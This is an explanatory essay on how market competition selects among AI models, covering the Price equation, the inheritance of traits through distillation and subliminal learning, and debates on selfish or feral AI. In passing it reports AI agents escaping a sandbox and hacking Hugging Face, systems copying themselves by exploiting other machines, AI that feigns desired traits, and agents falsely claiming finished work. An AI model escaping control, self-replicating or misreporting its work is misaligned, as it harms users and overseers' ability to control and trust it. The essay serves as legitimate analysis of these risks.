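# How fast, and on what traits, market competition selects among AI systems

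## What does it mean for a market to select among AI systems?

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by predicting, piece by piece, what comes next. Its behaviour depends on billions of numbers, called weights. A developer, usually a company such as OpenAI or Anthropic, sets these through training rather than by hand.

Training begins with an enormous body of text. An algorithm compares the model's prediction of the next word with the word that followed, adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this billions of times. A second stage turns the raw predictor into a usable assistant. When an answer can be checked, as with a sum or a program that must pass a test, the developer can use reinforcement learning, in which the model makes many attempts, a checker scores them, and training makes the higher-scoring behaviour more likely. For other answers,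 developers use human preferences, which *On “Preferences” and Preference Data*, a lecture from the RLHF Book, describes as "what we reach for when there is no right answer". People compare two answers and pick the better one.

The developer then freezes the weights, names them and puts them on sale. This named, fixed set of weights is a model version. Buyers use it through an app, often by subscription, or send it requests from their own software and pay by the token, the unit of text (a short word or part of one) that models process. Some developers also publish the weights of their models, called open-weight models, so that anyone can download, run and modify them. A version usually stays as it is. Anthropic, for instance, states that Claude Sonnet 4.6 will keep the same underlying model for its lifetime (Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues 2026, *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*).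 Improvements therefore mostly come in new versions. The developer sells a new version beside the old one for a while, then switches the old one off. It cannot switch off an open-weight version, because it cannot recall the copies.

### What the market selects among

Selection is a change in a population that happens because some members' traits lead them to gain share or leave more copies. A trait is any measurable property, such as accuracy, price, warmth of tone or reliability over a long job. In the market for AI, several things could count as the members of the population.

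The smallest unit a market can select is the prompt, in particular the system prompt, which is the set of standing instructions a business places before every conversation. Two firms can rent the same model version, give it different instructions, and offer customers noticeably different services. The next unit up is the model version, followed by the product, such as a coding tool that combines one or more versions with prompts, software and a price plan. The largest unit is the developer, which can survive the loss of a whole generation of models.

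In *Price's equation made clear* (2020), the biologist Andy Gardner lists four elements of any selection process: the unit, the arena (the set of units being compared), the character, and the target, which is fitness. For most of what follows, the unit is the model version, the arena is the set of versions that buyers could choose for a given kind of work, and fitness is the growth of a version's share over one period. Share can be measured by tokens processed or by revenue, and any claim about what the market selects for depends on that choice. A cheap model may process many tokens but earn little money, so it can gain share by one measure while losing it by the other.

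### Switching, revision and training

Suppose the answers people get from AI systems are more accurate in June than in January. Three different processes could explain this.

Buyers may have moved from less accurate models to more accurate ones. This switching raises average accuracy even if no model changes. Or a developer may have replaced its model with a better version while its customers stayed, which is revision. Training happens inside the developer, where an algorithm adjusts the weights in response to scored outputs.

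People easily confuse customers switching between AI systems with training, partly because training also selects, as when reinforcement learning keeps the behaviour that scores well. But in training a loss function or a grader scores single outputs, whereas customers judge the finished product and either pay for it or leave. The two are connected when developers revise their models. If a developer loses customers and trains its next model differently as a result, the market has influenced the weights. A developer may also revise its model because a researcher had a good idea, which has nothing to do with the market.

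### The Price equation

George Price, a chemist turned evolutionary theorist, found a formula around 1970 that separates switching from revision. Call the trait *z* and a model's share *q*. A model's fitness *w* is its share after the period divided by its share before, so a model that goes from 20% to 30% has a fitness of 1.5. Write Δz for the difference between a model and its successor in the same line. Then

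Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) + E(w Δz)

where z̄ is the average of the trait across the market and each model counts in proportion to its share. In words: the change in the average equals the covariance of fitness with the trait, plus the average change within lineages, in which growing lineages count for more. The covariance is positive when models with more of the trait tend to gain share. Gardner names it the selection term and the other the transmission term.

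The derivation starts from the new average trait value, which is the sum of each lineage's new share times its new trait value, or Σ q w (z + Δz). Subtracting the old average, Σ q z, leaves (Σ q w z − Σ q z) + Σ q w Δz. Shares add up to one both before and after, so average fitness is 1 and the term in brackets is, by definition, the covariance between fitness and trait value.

In a hypothetical market with three AI models, buyers look only at price. When they choose, they can't see how often each model completes a long job.

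| Model | Share before | Share after | Fitness | Price per million tokens | Long jobs completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ash | 50% | 40% | 0.8 | $10 | 60% |
| Birch | 30% | 30% | 1.0 | $6 | 50% |
| Cedar | 20% | 30% | 1.5 | $2 | 30% |

The average price falls from 0.5 × 10 + 0.3 × 6 + 0.2 × 2 = $7.20 to $6.40. No model's price changed, so the second term is zero and the whole 80-cent fall comes from the covariance term. This is expected, since buyers wanted cheap models.

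In the last column, average reliability falls from 51% to 48%, although again no model changed and no buyer preferred unreliable work. It fell because, among these three, the cheap model happened to be the unreliable one. Reliability is a correlated trait, meaning that it changes because of its link to the trait that buyers reward. If Cedar had completed 70% of long jobs instead of 30%, the same purchases would have raised the average from 59% to 60%.

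Now suppose that during the period Ash's developer releases a successor that completes 70% of long jobs. The selection term is still −3 points, but the transmission term is 0.5 × 0.8 × 10 = +4, so average reliability rises by one point, to 52%. An observer who tracked only the average might conclude that the market was selecting for reliability, when it was selecting against it.

Price also showed that the covariance equals the variance of the trait multiplied by the slope of a straight line fitted to fitness against the trait. In the example, the variance of price is 9.76 and the slope is about −0.08, which gives the same −0.8. So selection on a trait requires that models differ in it and that the differences correlate with growth. If all three models had been equally reliable, switching between them could not have changed average reliability.

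Matthijs van Veelen and colleagues compared the equation to a footballer's plan to win by scoring more goals than the other team, which is correct but unhelpful. Gardner answers that the equation was never meant as a forecast. It defines selection, and a definition is useful in the way that a child learning football needs to know how a team wins. Both points hold for a market. The formula can divide a past change into parts, but it cannot predict next year's shares. It also does not show why a trait and fitness go together. In the table, fitness covaries with reliability just as it does with price, and only outside knowledge of what buyers looked at can show which trait they rewarded and which merely accompanied it. A model may also gain share by luck, for example through a distribution deal unrelated to its traits. Gardner deals with chance by replacing realised fitness with expected fitness,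 which is harder to measure.

The split between switching and revision depends on whether an analyst counts versions or developers. When customers move from a developer's old version to its new one, an analyst who counts versions records switching, while one who counts developers records revision, because the developer's share has not changed. Both methods are valid, but their figures cannot be compared directly.

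### An experiment with prompts

Pilgrim and colleagues built a market in which a passenger trait moved in this way. They set up populations of twenty AI agents, all running Claude Sonnet 4.6 and differing only in their system prompts, and gave them sums with five-digit numbers for 25 rounds. Each agent started with 1,000 units of currency and earned 100 for any answer, right or wrong. A new agent replaced each one whose balance fell below zero. The same language model wrote the new agent's prompt by rewriting that of one of the five most profitable survivors. The agents did not know the payment rule and got no feedback, so they could not plan around it.

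In one condition, agents lost 500 units for each wrong answer and nothing for tokens, and accuracy rose from 37% to 94%. In another, they lost one unit for each output token and nothing for wrong answers. Average use fell from 309 tokens to 160, and accuracy fell from 37% to 10%. The surviving prompts had lines such as "You are a silent calculator". A model that does not write out its working gets long multiplications wrong. Across all 1,751 agents, the correlation between tokens used and accuracy was 0.82.

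The selection pressure was severe. An agent that used the starting average of 309 tokens lost about 209 units per round and went bankrupt in the fifth round. In eight of the ten runs under token pricing, every agent in the final round descended from a single founder.

A third condition removed agents at random, so only the transmission term and chance could change accuracy. Accuracy still rose from 38% to 67%. The rise was not statistically significant over ten runs, but it is large enough to suggest that the rewriting step itself tends to produce more careful prompts, and that perhaps half of the climb to 94% was not due to selection. The collapse under token pricing is the firmer result because it went against this upward drift.

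The experiment shows that selection on cost can lower a quality that nobody pays for. The result may not generalize, because the experiment used only one model and one kind of task. Its payment rule also rewarded wrong answers as much as right ones, whereas real customers sometimes notice when their sums are wrong.

### Why it matters whether markets can do this

Much of the interest in the question comes from an argument that Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), summarised in MIRI's *AGI Ruin* (2022). He argues that a system with a false belief makes false predictions, and "reality hits back", but that a system with the wrong goals gets no similar correction if those goals led to acceptable behaviour in the cases its trainers tested. He concludes that once a system's abilities begin to extend far beyond the training situations, good values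 will not extend with them.

His colleague Nate Soares makes the same point in terms of attractors in *A central AI alignment problem* (2022). He argues that many different training tasks teach the same lessons about how to think accurately, so systems tend towards competence from many starting points. A competent system could have many different aims, however, and nothing similar draws it towards the ones its makers intended. Both writers use the example of human evolution, which selected for leaving descendants and produced people who invented contraception. *More on Intelligence as Prediction and Steering*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, adds that all predictions are scored against the same reality, so systems that predict well converge on similar predictions, but systems that steer well need not steer towards the same outcomes.

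*Some reasons alignment doesn't generalise well*, a more recent essay from Goodfire AI, describes a model that learns from its training data the false habit of starting answers to logarithm problems with the digit 2. The habit later spoils a calculation, and the code that relies on that calculation fails or models a suspension bridge badly. The model traces the error and stops relying on the habit. If the same model had also learned a goal of making people dependent on it, no such failure would lead it to correct that goal.

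*“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*, a review of the debate, contrasts this argument with the case made by Quintin Pope and Beren Millidge, whose side holds that a robust motive to be obedient or helpful can guide a system through a wide variety of new situations. Pessimists ask whether training instilled that motive or only something that resembled it. This dispute is about values. The argument's claim about competence is less controversial, but it also has a gap.

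The gap is in long-horizon competence, meaning skill at tasks whose success becomes clear only after many dependent steps or a long time. The faulty logarithm is obvious within minutes, but a poor three-year plan for a company's suppliers may look fine for two years. Long tasks also provide little feedback. A million tokens of training text provide roughly a million small corrections, while a year-long project that someone judges at the end provides only one, which does not identify which of several hundred decisions was at fault. In a 2025 talk, *Longer-Horizon Task Training*, the machine-learning researcher Jason Weston named weak credit assignment from outcome-only rewards as one of three core challenges for long tasks.

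Short tests are a poor substitute for long ones if errors compound. Models that get 99% and 99.9% of steps right are nearly indistinguishable on a single step, but they will complete a chain of 100 dependent steps about 37% and 90% of the time, respectively, assuming that errors are independent and nobody repairs them.

*The Scale Problem in AI* raises the general worry that a model trained on episodes of a fixed length will struggle with whatever happens only over longer stretches, and that longer episodes take longer to collect. The essay also describes ways around this limit. A long train journey is a series of short movements, and books compress decades into pages that a model can read. One commenter on the essay objected that extra time also helps an agent, which can use it to notice mistakes and recover. These replies show that the limit is not absolute, but real results that take a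 long time to arrive are still scarce.

Selection across a population of models might make them better at long projects, because it doesn't require credit assignment. Suppose thousands of firms give long projects to a dozen models. A year later, some projects have failed. The firms drop the models that failed them without knowing which step went wrong, and developers copy the models that kept their customers. Evolution is a precedent for this, since according to *The Scale Problem in AI* it adapted humans to timescales longer than a lifetime, because the reproduction of distant descendants also counts towards fitness.

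The Price equation breaks that claim into testable parts. Models must differ in long-horizon competence. Their market shares must covary with it, either because buyers learn how the long jobs turned out or because it correlates with something buyers do see. Later models must inherit it. These conditions are in effect the variation, unequal reproduction and heredity that the biologist Richard Lewontin required for natural selection in 1970. The covariance must also have the right sign, which it did not in the table above. The equation applies to values as well as competence, so whatever aims accompany the winning traits will spread with them.

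Timing may be the hardest part. If a version is on sale for one year and a project using it takes three, the project's result comes too late to affect that version's market share. It can affect only the developer, whose current models may have little in common with the one that failed.

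## How do AI models vary, and what do they inherit from one another?

The result of a three-year project can affect a developer's current models only if those models share something with the version that did the work. Likewise, any trait the market rewards spreads only as far as later models inherit it.

In *The Units of Selection* (1970), Lewontin set out three conditions for evolution by natural selection. The members of a population must differ (variation), the differences must affect how many descendants each member leaves (differential reproduction), and offspring must resemble their parents in those respects (heredity). He specified no mechanism of inheritance, so anything that makes offspring resemble their parents, including genes, would meet the last condition.

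In the AI market, customers produce differential reproduction by switching from one model to another, while variation and heredity depend mostly on how developers build models. Breeders measure heritability as a slope, so if parents ten units above average have offspring five units above average, the heritability is 0.5. Heritability would be 1 if each model were an exact copy of its predecessor and 0 if it inherited nothing from it. Real models fall between the two, and one model can have several parents, since its weights, training text and training method may come from different places.

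### Copying the weights

The most exact way for one model to inherit from another is by copying its weights. A downloaded copy of an open-weight model is identical to the original, but developers usually then change it. Fine-tuning continues the training on a smaller, more specialised set of examples. Developers can also leave the original weights alone and train a small set of extra ones, called an adapter, to use with them. Quantization rounds the weights so that the model can run on cheaper machines. Merging combines the weights of two or more models.

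*Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) traced this kind of descent across 1.86 million models on Hugging Face, the largest public site for sharing them. People who upload a modified model can tag it with the name of the model it came from, and the researchers used these tags to build family trees. IBM's Granite 3.1, for example, had 146 descendants over five generations. Eighteen came directly from the base model, five by fine-tuning and thirteen by quantization, and only two of the eighteen had descendants of their own. Some other families span nearly 40 generations.

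To measure how alike related models are, the researchers compared the short record that Hugging Face keeps for each model, which lists details such as its licence, languages and task. They calculated how much two records overlapped by counting the terms in each and giving rare terms more weight. They used only fine-tuning links, so that each model had one parent. Related models of every kind were more alike than two models picked at random, so there is a kind of heredity among models.

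However, siblings resembled each other more than they resembled their parent. Random copying errors would produce the opposite, because each sibling is one step from the parent and two steps from the other sibling. Siblings can end up closer to each other only if they tend to change in the same direction.

About 15% of 320,065 links between parent and child models involved a change of licence, mostly from restrictive or commercial licences to permissive ones. The licence for Google's Gemma models forbids certain uses, such as generating sexually explicit content. Its most common replacements were the Apache and MIT licences, neither of which restricts what people use a model for. Models that listed many languages had descendants that listed few, usually including English. A child model's documentation was on average about half as long as its parent's, and roughly 30% of derivative models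 had documentation containing the words "automatically generated" or "generated automatically".

Laufer and colleagues suggest that pressure from the surrounding market may explain these drifts, but they can't establish this from their data. In the Price equation, a change between parent and child belongs to the transmission term, and it would occur even if every model had the same number of descendants. Shared fine-tuning software could also explain part of the likeness between siblings, because it fills in the same fields. The records are labels that someone typed or a program generated. A model can lose its licence and half its documentation while its weights barely change, so the study provides little evidence about how well reliability or accuracy passes down a family. It also leaves out closed models, which account for many of the best-known products.

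### Copying the outputs

Rivals cannot download a closed model, but they can buy its answers and train their own models on them. This is called distillation, and companies routinely use it to make smaller, cheaper versions of their own large models. It becomes contentious when the answers come from a competitor's model.

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused three Chinese developers of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. It attributed more than 13 million to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and 150,000 to DeepSeek. That is an average of only about 670 exchanges per account, and Anthropic says it recognised the campaigns by their coordination, including shared payment methods and matching timing.

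The alleged requests concentrated on reasoning over many steps, using software tools and writing code, which Anthropic considers Claude's most distinctive abilities. According to the company, DeepSeek also asked Claude to write out the reasoning behind finished answers, to grade answers against a rubric, and to produce versions of politically sensitive answers that would pass Chinese censorship. A distiller can therefore choose which traits to copy, and can do so quickly. When Anthropic released a new model in the middle of MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax allegedly redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours, before many customers could have compared it with the old one.

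Anthropic says it identified the developers from internet addresses and request records, but it did not publish those records, so outsiders cannot check the attribution. It also used the episode to argue for export controls on chips, a policy it already supported. OpenAI made a similar complaint about DeepSeek to a committee of the US House of Representatives, according to the law and policy site Just Security. Fortune (2026) raised the question of where standard industry practice begins. Anthropic calls distillation "a widely used and legitimate training method" but objects that the developers breached its terms of service and regional restrictions. It gives no measurement of how much the three developers gained.

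Distillation copies the teacher's responses to the distiller's prompts, so behavior those prompts don't elicit is mostly lost. Anthropic says that illicitly distilled copies of Claude are unlikely to keep the safeguards that stop it from helping with, say, biological weapons. That is plausible, since a distiller who wants coding skill has no reason to collect refusals, but Anthropic doesn't report testing the copies.

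Synthetic data is the wider category. It includes exercises and worked solutions that developers generate with existing models, and web pages that models wrote. Developers often collect these pages without knowing which model wrote them, or whether one did, so they don't choose which model their own model inherits from. Ilia Shumailov and colleagues showed in 2024 that when each generation of models trains on the previous generation's output, the rare parts of the original data disappear first.

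### Traits that nobody meant to copy

A student model can inherit a trait from its teacher even when the training data is filtered to remove any mention of that trait. In an experiment first circulated in 2025, Alex Cloud and colleagues instructed a teacher model to love a particular animal and then had it continue lists of random numbers. They discarded any output that mentioned the trait and trained a student on the rest. When asked for its favourite animal, the student named the teacher's more often than a control student did, although the teacher's data contained only numbers. The researchers called this subliminal learning. They also found it when the teacher produced code or written-out reasoning instead of numbers, and when the trait was a tendency towards harmful behaviour.

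van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026), in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, repeated the experiment and extended it to politicians. A control student based on Alibaba's Qwen model named Donald Trump in about 0.06% of its answers, and a student whose teacher favoured Trump named him in about 78%. Inspecting the data would probably not have revealed this. A simple classifier trained to tell a biased teacher's numbers from ordinary ones scored 0.53, where 0.5 is guessing. The training also disturbed other behaviour. In the animal experiments, the share of Qwen's answers that simply named one animal fell from about 99% to about 50%.

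However, the effect often fails. In the same study, Qwen students became less likely to name elephants, dogs or tigers after training on numbers from teachers that favored them, and the French model Ministral showed almost no effect for any trait. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* that the effect depended on the size of the adapter, set by its rank. Adapters that were too small or too large transmitted little, and the effect disappeared when they trained all the weights. The effect also depended on the system prompt. One student named wolves in 50% of its answers with the system prompt used in training and in 13% without it, compared with 9% for the original model.

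Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, dispute the claim that adapters are necessary, because they produced subliminal learning in a small model while training all its weights. They also tested Cloud and colleagues' explanation that, when teacher and student start from the same weights, a training step that brings the student's numbers closer to the teacher's tends to bring the rest of its behaviour closer too. If that explanation is right, traits should not pass between unrelated models.

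Tang and colleagues counted a run as a success when the student's probability of naming the animal was higher than in any control run. When teacher and student came from the same model, 97% of runs succeeded, with a median gain among them of 35 percentage points. When the two had different starting weights and had seen their training data in a different order, 19% succeeded, with a median gain of under one point. Between two model families, the figures were 14% and 2.5 points. Transfer can therefore occur without shared starting weights, but the effect is usually tiny. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation (2026)* reports no transfer in either direction between Qwen and OLMo, a model from the Allen Institute for AI. The results are compatible because Tang and colleagues searched many training settings for any sign of transfer.

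Hidden traits passing between unlike models is a danger made harder to dismiss by two studies that Tang and colleagues cite, in which preferences passed between model families through filtered prose, which can carry more information than numbers can. Tang and colleagues also found more consistent transfer when the student trained on the teacher's full set of probabilities for each next token. A company distilling its own model has those probabilities, while a competitor buying answers generally sees only text. Hidden traits should therefore pass more easily between one developer's successive models than between rivals' models.

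Scores can also carry traits between models. *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that a student model trained only on its own outputs and a judge model's scores can pick up a hidden trait of the judge. The transfer stopped when the researchers removed the difference in scores between judges. If this also works between different developers' models, a developer that uses a rival's model as a grader could import some of that model's habits without importing any of its text. Buyers who choose a model for its coding may then help spread preferences that neither they nor the developer have noticed.

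### Methods and staff

Published methods are easy to copy because they consist of mathematics and code. Edward Hu and colleagues at Microsoft published the adapter technique in 2021, and it is now a standard way to fine-tune models of every size. DeepSeek published a reinforcement-learning method called GRPO in 2024, and other groups soon adopted it. But papers leave out the training data and many practical details. Those details can matter a lot. In the adapter experiments, changing the rank alone was enough to create or remove an inherited trait. Leading developers also publish less than they once did. For example, OpenAI withheld the model's size, architecture and training data from its 2023 report on GPT-4.

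Employees who change companies bring some knowledge that papers omit, such as which experiments failed and how to keep a large training run from breaking down. Former OpenAI staff founded Anthropic in 2021, and California, where both companies are based, generally does not enforce agreements that bar people from joining a competitor. Departing staff can't lawfully take weights, code or data, and their knowledge goes out of date as methods change. A fine-tuned model on Hugging Face can be tagged with its base model, but no similar tag records whose experience went into a model, so the evidence on this kind of inheritance is mostly anecdotal.

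The combined effect of all these channels is easier to measure than the effect of each one alone. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both got a multiple-choice question wrong. Among 71 models on Helm, a public leaderboard run by Stanford University, this happened 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. Among 349 models on a Hugging Face leaderboard, the figures were 42% and 13%.

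Two models from the same company agree only a little more than two from different companies, which suggests that models don't inherit their errors mainly from their own developer's earlier models. After accounting for accuracy, a shared developer added about two percentage points of agreement on Helm and seven on Hugging Face, where a shared architecture added another eight. Accuracy mattered more on Helm, where agreement rose by an estimated 13 points when both models were one standard deviation more accurate than average. Two accurate models from rival companies thus tend to make more similar mistakes than two average models from the same company.

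Heredity requires offspring to resemble their parents more than they resemble others, and on this measure the difference is small. Part of the agreement among models may come from the test. The benchmark has some wrong answer keys, and good models that answer those questions correctly will appear to share an error.

### Are models becoming more alike?

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compares forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 yes-or-no questions about events whose outcomes are now known, and reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between their errors. It suggests overlapping training data, similar training on human feedback and similar architectures as causes. These correlations overstate how similar the models' judgments are, because each error is the forecast minus the outcome, and all three models face the same outcomes. Three forecasters who answered 50% to every question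 would have perfectly correlated errors without sharing any knowledge.

The best-known evidence that AI models give similar answers comes from *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025), which collected 50 answers from each model to each of 100 open-ended requests. The paper measured similarity with embeddings, which convert texts into lists of numbers, with similar lists for texts with related meanings. Answers from different models to the same request had an average similarity between 0.71 and 0.82, compared with 0.1 to 0.2 for unrelated answers. When asked to describe a range of phone cases, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o both wrote "Elevate your iPhone with our".

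Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, object that answers to the same request share a topic and vocabulary even when their ideas differ. They found that pairs of such answers that made different points had a median similarity of about 0.7, and between 20% and 32% of these pairs passed the 0.8 mark that the original study treated as convergence. The original pairs passed it two to three times as often, so some effect remains.

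They reanalyzed one example from Jiang and colleagues, who had described metaphors about time as falling into two groups, with time as a river or as a weaver. In a new set of 750 answers from 15 models, 80% mentioned a river, which is still heavy concentration, and the rest were spread over many other images, including a sculptor and a pickpocket. Jiang and colleagues collected no human answers for comparison, but other studies of creative tasks have found people's answers considerably more varied than models' answers.

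How quickly models are becoming more alike depends on the measure. *Are LLMs becoming similarly creative?* (Patel, Crossman and colleagues, 2026) tested 68 models released between March 2023 and July 2026, comparing only models from different providers. On a psychological test that asks for unusual uses of everyday objects, the average distance between their answers fell from about 0.50 to below 0.40. On real users' open-ended requests, it fell only from about 0.34 to just above 0.32. The trend was downward in all 1,000 redraws of the sample of models.

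*Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (Qiu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tracked five model families from 2024 to 2026 on 25 measures, including vocabulary, sentence structure, layout and ways of opening and closing an answer. Answers from the same model became more alike on 17 of the 22 measures that changed significantly, while answers from different models moved further apart on 14 of 21. But the paper also found the models converging on embeddings, so the two studies agree on the measure they share. Embeddings miss much of what readers notice. In one test, embedding similarity had a correlation of 0.42 with human judges' ratings of shared meaning, while a method that matched answers sentence by sentence reached 0.61.

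The most likely interpretation is that models are converging on the general content of their answers while their styles stay distinct or even grow more so. Buyers can notice style immediately, so the market can still select on it.

### Why less variation slows selection

Selection acts on differences. Combining the breeders' slope with Price's result gives

R = h² × b × V

where R is the change that later models keep, h² is heritability, b is how strongly a model's growth depends on the trait, and V is the variance of the trait across the market.

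Suppose three models with equal shares complete 70%, 50% and 30% of long jobs, and buyers know it. Each model's share grows by 1% for every point it is above average and shrinks by 1% for every point below. After one period, the average completion rate, weighted by share, rises from 50% to 52.7%. If the models completed 60%, 50% and 40% instead, the average would rise by only 0.7 points. Halving the gaps cuts the gain to a quarter because the gain is proportional to the variance, which depends on the square of the differences. If later models inherit only half of their parents' advantage, half of the gain disappears.

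When a competitor distils the leading model's coding skill, the skill spreads without any customer switching models. The leader is fit in the sense that later models copy from it, but the copying also closes the gap in skill that would have given customers a reason to switch.

Selection also reduces variation by itself. Eicher (2026), in *Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence*, simulated populations of models in which those with better test scores left more copies. Without new variation, strong selection reduced the population to a few traits almost at once, and weaker selection led to much the same result more slowly. New variation in the simulation comes from random changes, which Eicher likens to fine-tuning, mixing data or training on human feedback. Developers add variation deliberately with every new training run, so a market is unlikely to run out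 of it altogether.

For long-horizon competence, similarity between models is most damaging when they fail on the same projects. A customer whose project fails gains nothing by switching to a model that would also have failed on it, and the switch provides no evidence about which model is better. Kim and colleagues simulated a similar problem in hiring, with twenty firms that each picked a language model at random to rank applicants for the same job and interviewed the top quarter. About 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere, whereas independent random rankings would have left out about 0.3%. Some of those applicants may have been unsuitable, but even though the firms chose among different models, applicants had far fewer separate chances than the number of firms suggests.

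None of these studies directly measures how much models vary in their ability to complete long tasks. They compare metaphors, slogans and multiple-choice answers, which models produce in seconds or minutes. Because errors compound, models that perform almost identically on these short tasks can still differ greatly on long ones.

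## Is this selection like natural selection?

AI models differ, later ones resemble earlier ones, and some win more customers than others, so the market roughly meets Lewontin's three conditions. Wolves, which evolved by natural selection, and dachshunds, which people bred, also meet them. The conditions don't specify who or what does the selecting, and people have long disputed how much that affects which traits spread.

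### Hendrycks's argument

The current round of the dispute began in 2023, when Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, argued that natural selection tends to produce selfish behaviour, and that competition among companies and armed forces may make natural selection a dominant influence on AI. By selfish he means behaviour that spreads an organism's or a program's own information at the expense of others, whether or not it is intended, as when a cuckoo lays its egg in another bird's nest.

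In his account, firms hand more and more work to AI agents and set limits on what the agents may do. One firm tells its agent never to break the law, and another tells its agent not to get caught. The second agent can do everything the first can and some things the first may not, so it tends to earn more. Its owner grows, and rivals copy the agent. Meanwhile, every month without a visible mistake gives managers a reason to check less. None of these firms wants a dishonest machine, but a careful developer can't prevent the outcome alone, because less careful ones take its customers.

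A small advantage can be enough to shift a market. Suppose lax agents start with a 10% share, and their share grows 5% faster each quarter than that of strict agents. Lax agents would hold about 23% of the market after five years and half of it after a little over eleven.

The argument is weakest where it assumes that laxity gives a competitive advantage. The hypothetical above stipulates the 5%. If customers, courts or insurers punish lax agents, the figure could be negative, and by the same arithmetic those agents would disappear from the market.

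### Breeding instead of wild selection

In *The Selfish Machine?* (2025), Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich accept that AI development meets Lewontin's conditions but deny that selfishness follows. They use Peter Godfrey-Smith's framework, in which a process can be more or less Darwinian along several dimensions. In the standard biological case, traits pass from parents to offspring, change comes in small random steps, and nothing foresees the result. AI developers, by contrast, borrow from rivals, replace whole designs at once, and have some idea of what a change will do.

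Boudry and Friederich put most weight on the foresight people use in choosing which systems survive. Dog breeders wanted meek animals and stopped dogs that bit people from breeding, which produced an animal that is close to the opposite of selfish towards people. Biologists usually call a population domesticated when humans control its reproduction, and feral when it has escaped that control. Today's commercial models are domesticated by this definition, since people decide which ones to train, release and withdraw. Domestication doesn't guarantee safety, since breeders have also produced fighting dogs and an army could breed AI systems for lethality.

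For markets, the paper's main evidence comes from aviation and nuclear power, which both became safer while companies competed. Airlines that neglected safety lost passengers, and the security failures behind the 1988 Lockerbie bombing contributed to Pan Am's bankruptcy. But plane crashes are easy to see, and Boudry and Friederich credit regulation and liability law as well as customers. *The Selfish Machine* (Boudry, 2025) names public fear of radiation as the main cause of nuclear power's safety gains, apart from the technology itself. The two industries show that safety can improve while companies compete, but not that competition would improve it without visible accidents and strict rules.

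A clever enough system could also work out which traits its breeders want and pretend to have them. Boudry and Friederich answer that a system would need selfish aims before it had any reason to pretend, so deception can't explain how selection produced those aims. This is a fair reply to Hendrycks, but it doesn't cover systems that acquire selfish aims in some other way, for example because staying switched on helps with almost any task. Boudry and Friederich expressly set that possibility aside.

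The two sides agree about one case. If AI systems copied themselves without human supervision and competed for computing power, Boudry and Friederich would expect the selfish ones to win, as Hendrycks does.

### The 2026 exchange

An exchange in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS) addressed how close that case is. It began with *Evolvable AI: Threats of a new major transition in evolution* (2026), by the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels. They use "evolvable AI" to mean systems whose components, learning rules and conditions of use can themselves evolve. Their abstract distinguishes "breeder" scenarios, in which humans set the criteria and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises in an open environment.

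That is nearly Boudry and Friederich's distinction between domestic and feral, so the disagreement is about which category current systems belong in. One test case is the Darwin Gödel Machine, a program that uses a language model to write new versions of a coding agent and tests each one. Müller and colleagues see such techniques as moving towards an ecosystem. Boudry, in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, points out that humans chose the coding tests, and that an agent's score on them largely determines whether it leaves descendants. On the evidence he gives, the program is still a highly automated form of breeding.

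Müller and colleagues also object to the breeding analogy itself. Farmers selected cattle for milk and maize for larger cobs, and neither trait helps the animal or plant escape. Developers select AI systems for cognitive ability, which does affect whether people can control them. Boudry answers that chess programs now far outplay every grandmaster and are no harder to control than they were decades ago. This example is weaker than he makes it sound, because a chess program can only move pieces, whereas an AI agent may have a web browser, passwords and permission to run code.

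A commenter on a later essay by Boudry cited a July 2026 case in which OpenAI's agents broke out of an isolated test environment and hacked Hugging Face. The case supports Müller and colleagues on the narrow point that more capable systems are harder to control. It doesn't show that competition among models selected for a wish to escape, since nobody has traced the behaviour to a line of earlier models that gained customers because of it.

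Boudry sent PNAS a short version of his reply, titled "Domesticated, not feral", in which he argued that Müller, Steels and Szathmáry overstate how near the danger is. In *Reply to Boudry* (2026), they invoked the precautionary principle, under which a lack of scientific certainty is no reason to delay measures against irreversible harm. They also cited experiments in which AI systems copied themselves, in one case by exploiting weaknesses in other machines. They concede that this ability didn't come from evolution, but argue that it makes an ecosystem scenario possible. In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry countered that precaution has harms of its own, such as tens of thousands of deaths from fossil-fuel pollution that nuclear power could have prevented. But he supports a ban on releasing self-replicating agents.

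They differ more on what would follow an escape. *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's summary of the paper, compares imperfect control to antibiotics, which leave the resistant bacteria to multiply. Boudry accepts the comparison and expects an arms race like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software, which has run for decades without catastrophe. Rana and Singh (2026) add in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds* that regulators can't use the distinction between breeders and ecosystems until someone turns it into measurable thresholds.

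Boudry's last essay goes too far in arguing that a deployed language model has no stake in deceiving anyone because its future propagation doesn't depend on whether the deception works. In ordinary markets, an agent that persuades a customer it has finished a job, when it hasn't, may keep that customer, and its developer may then build the next version on the same weights and methods. This can happen even if the model doesn't want anything. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026) studies this kind of process, in which the reproduction of AI lineages depends on how humans respond to them.

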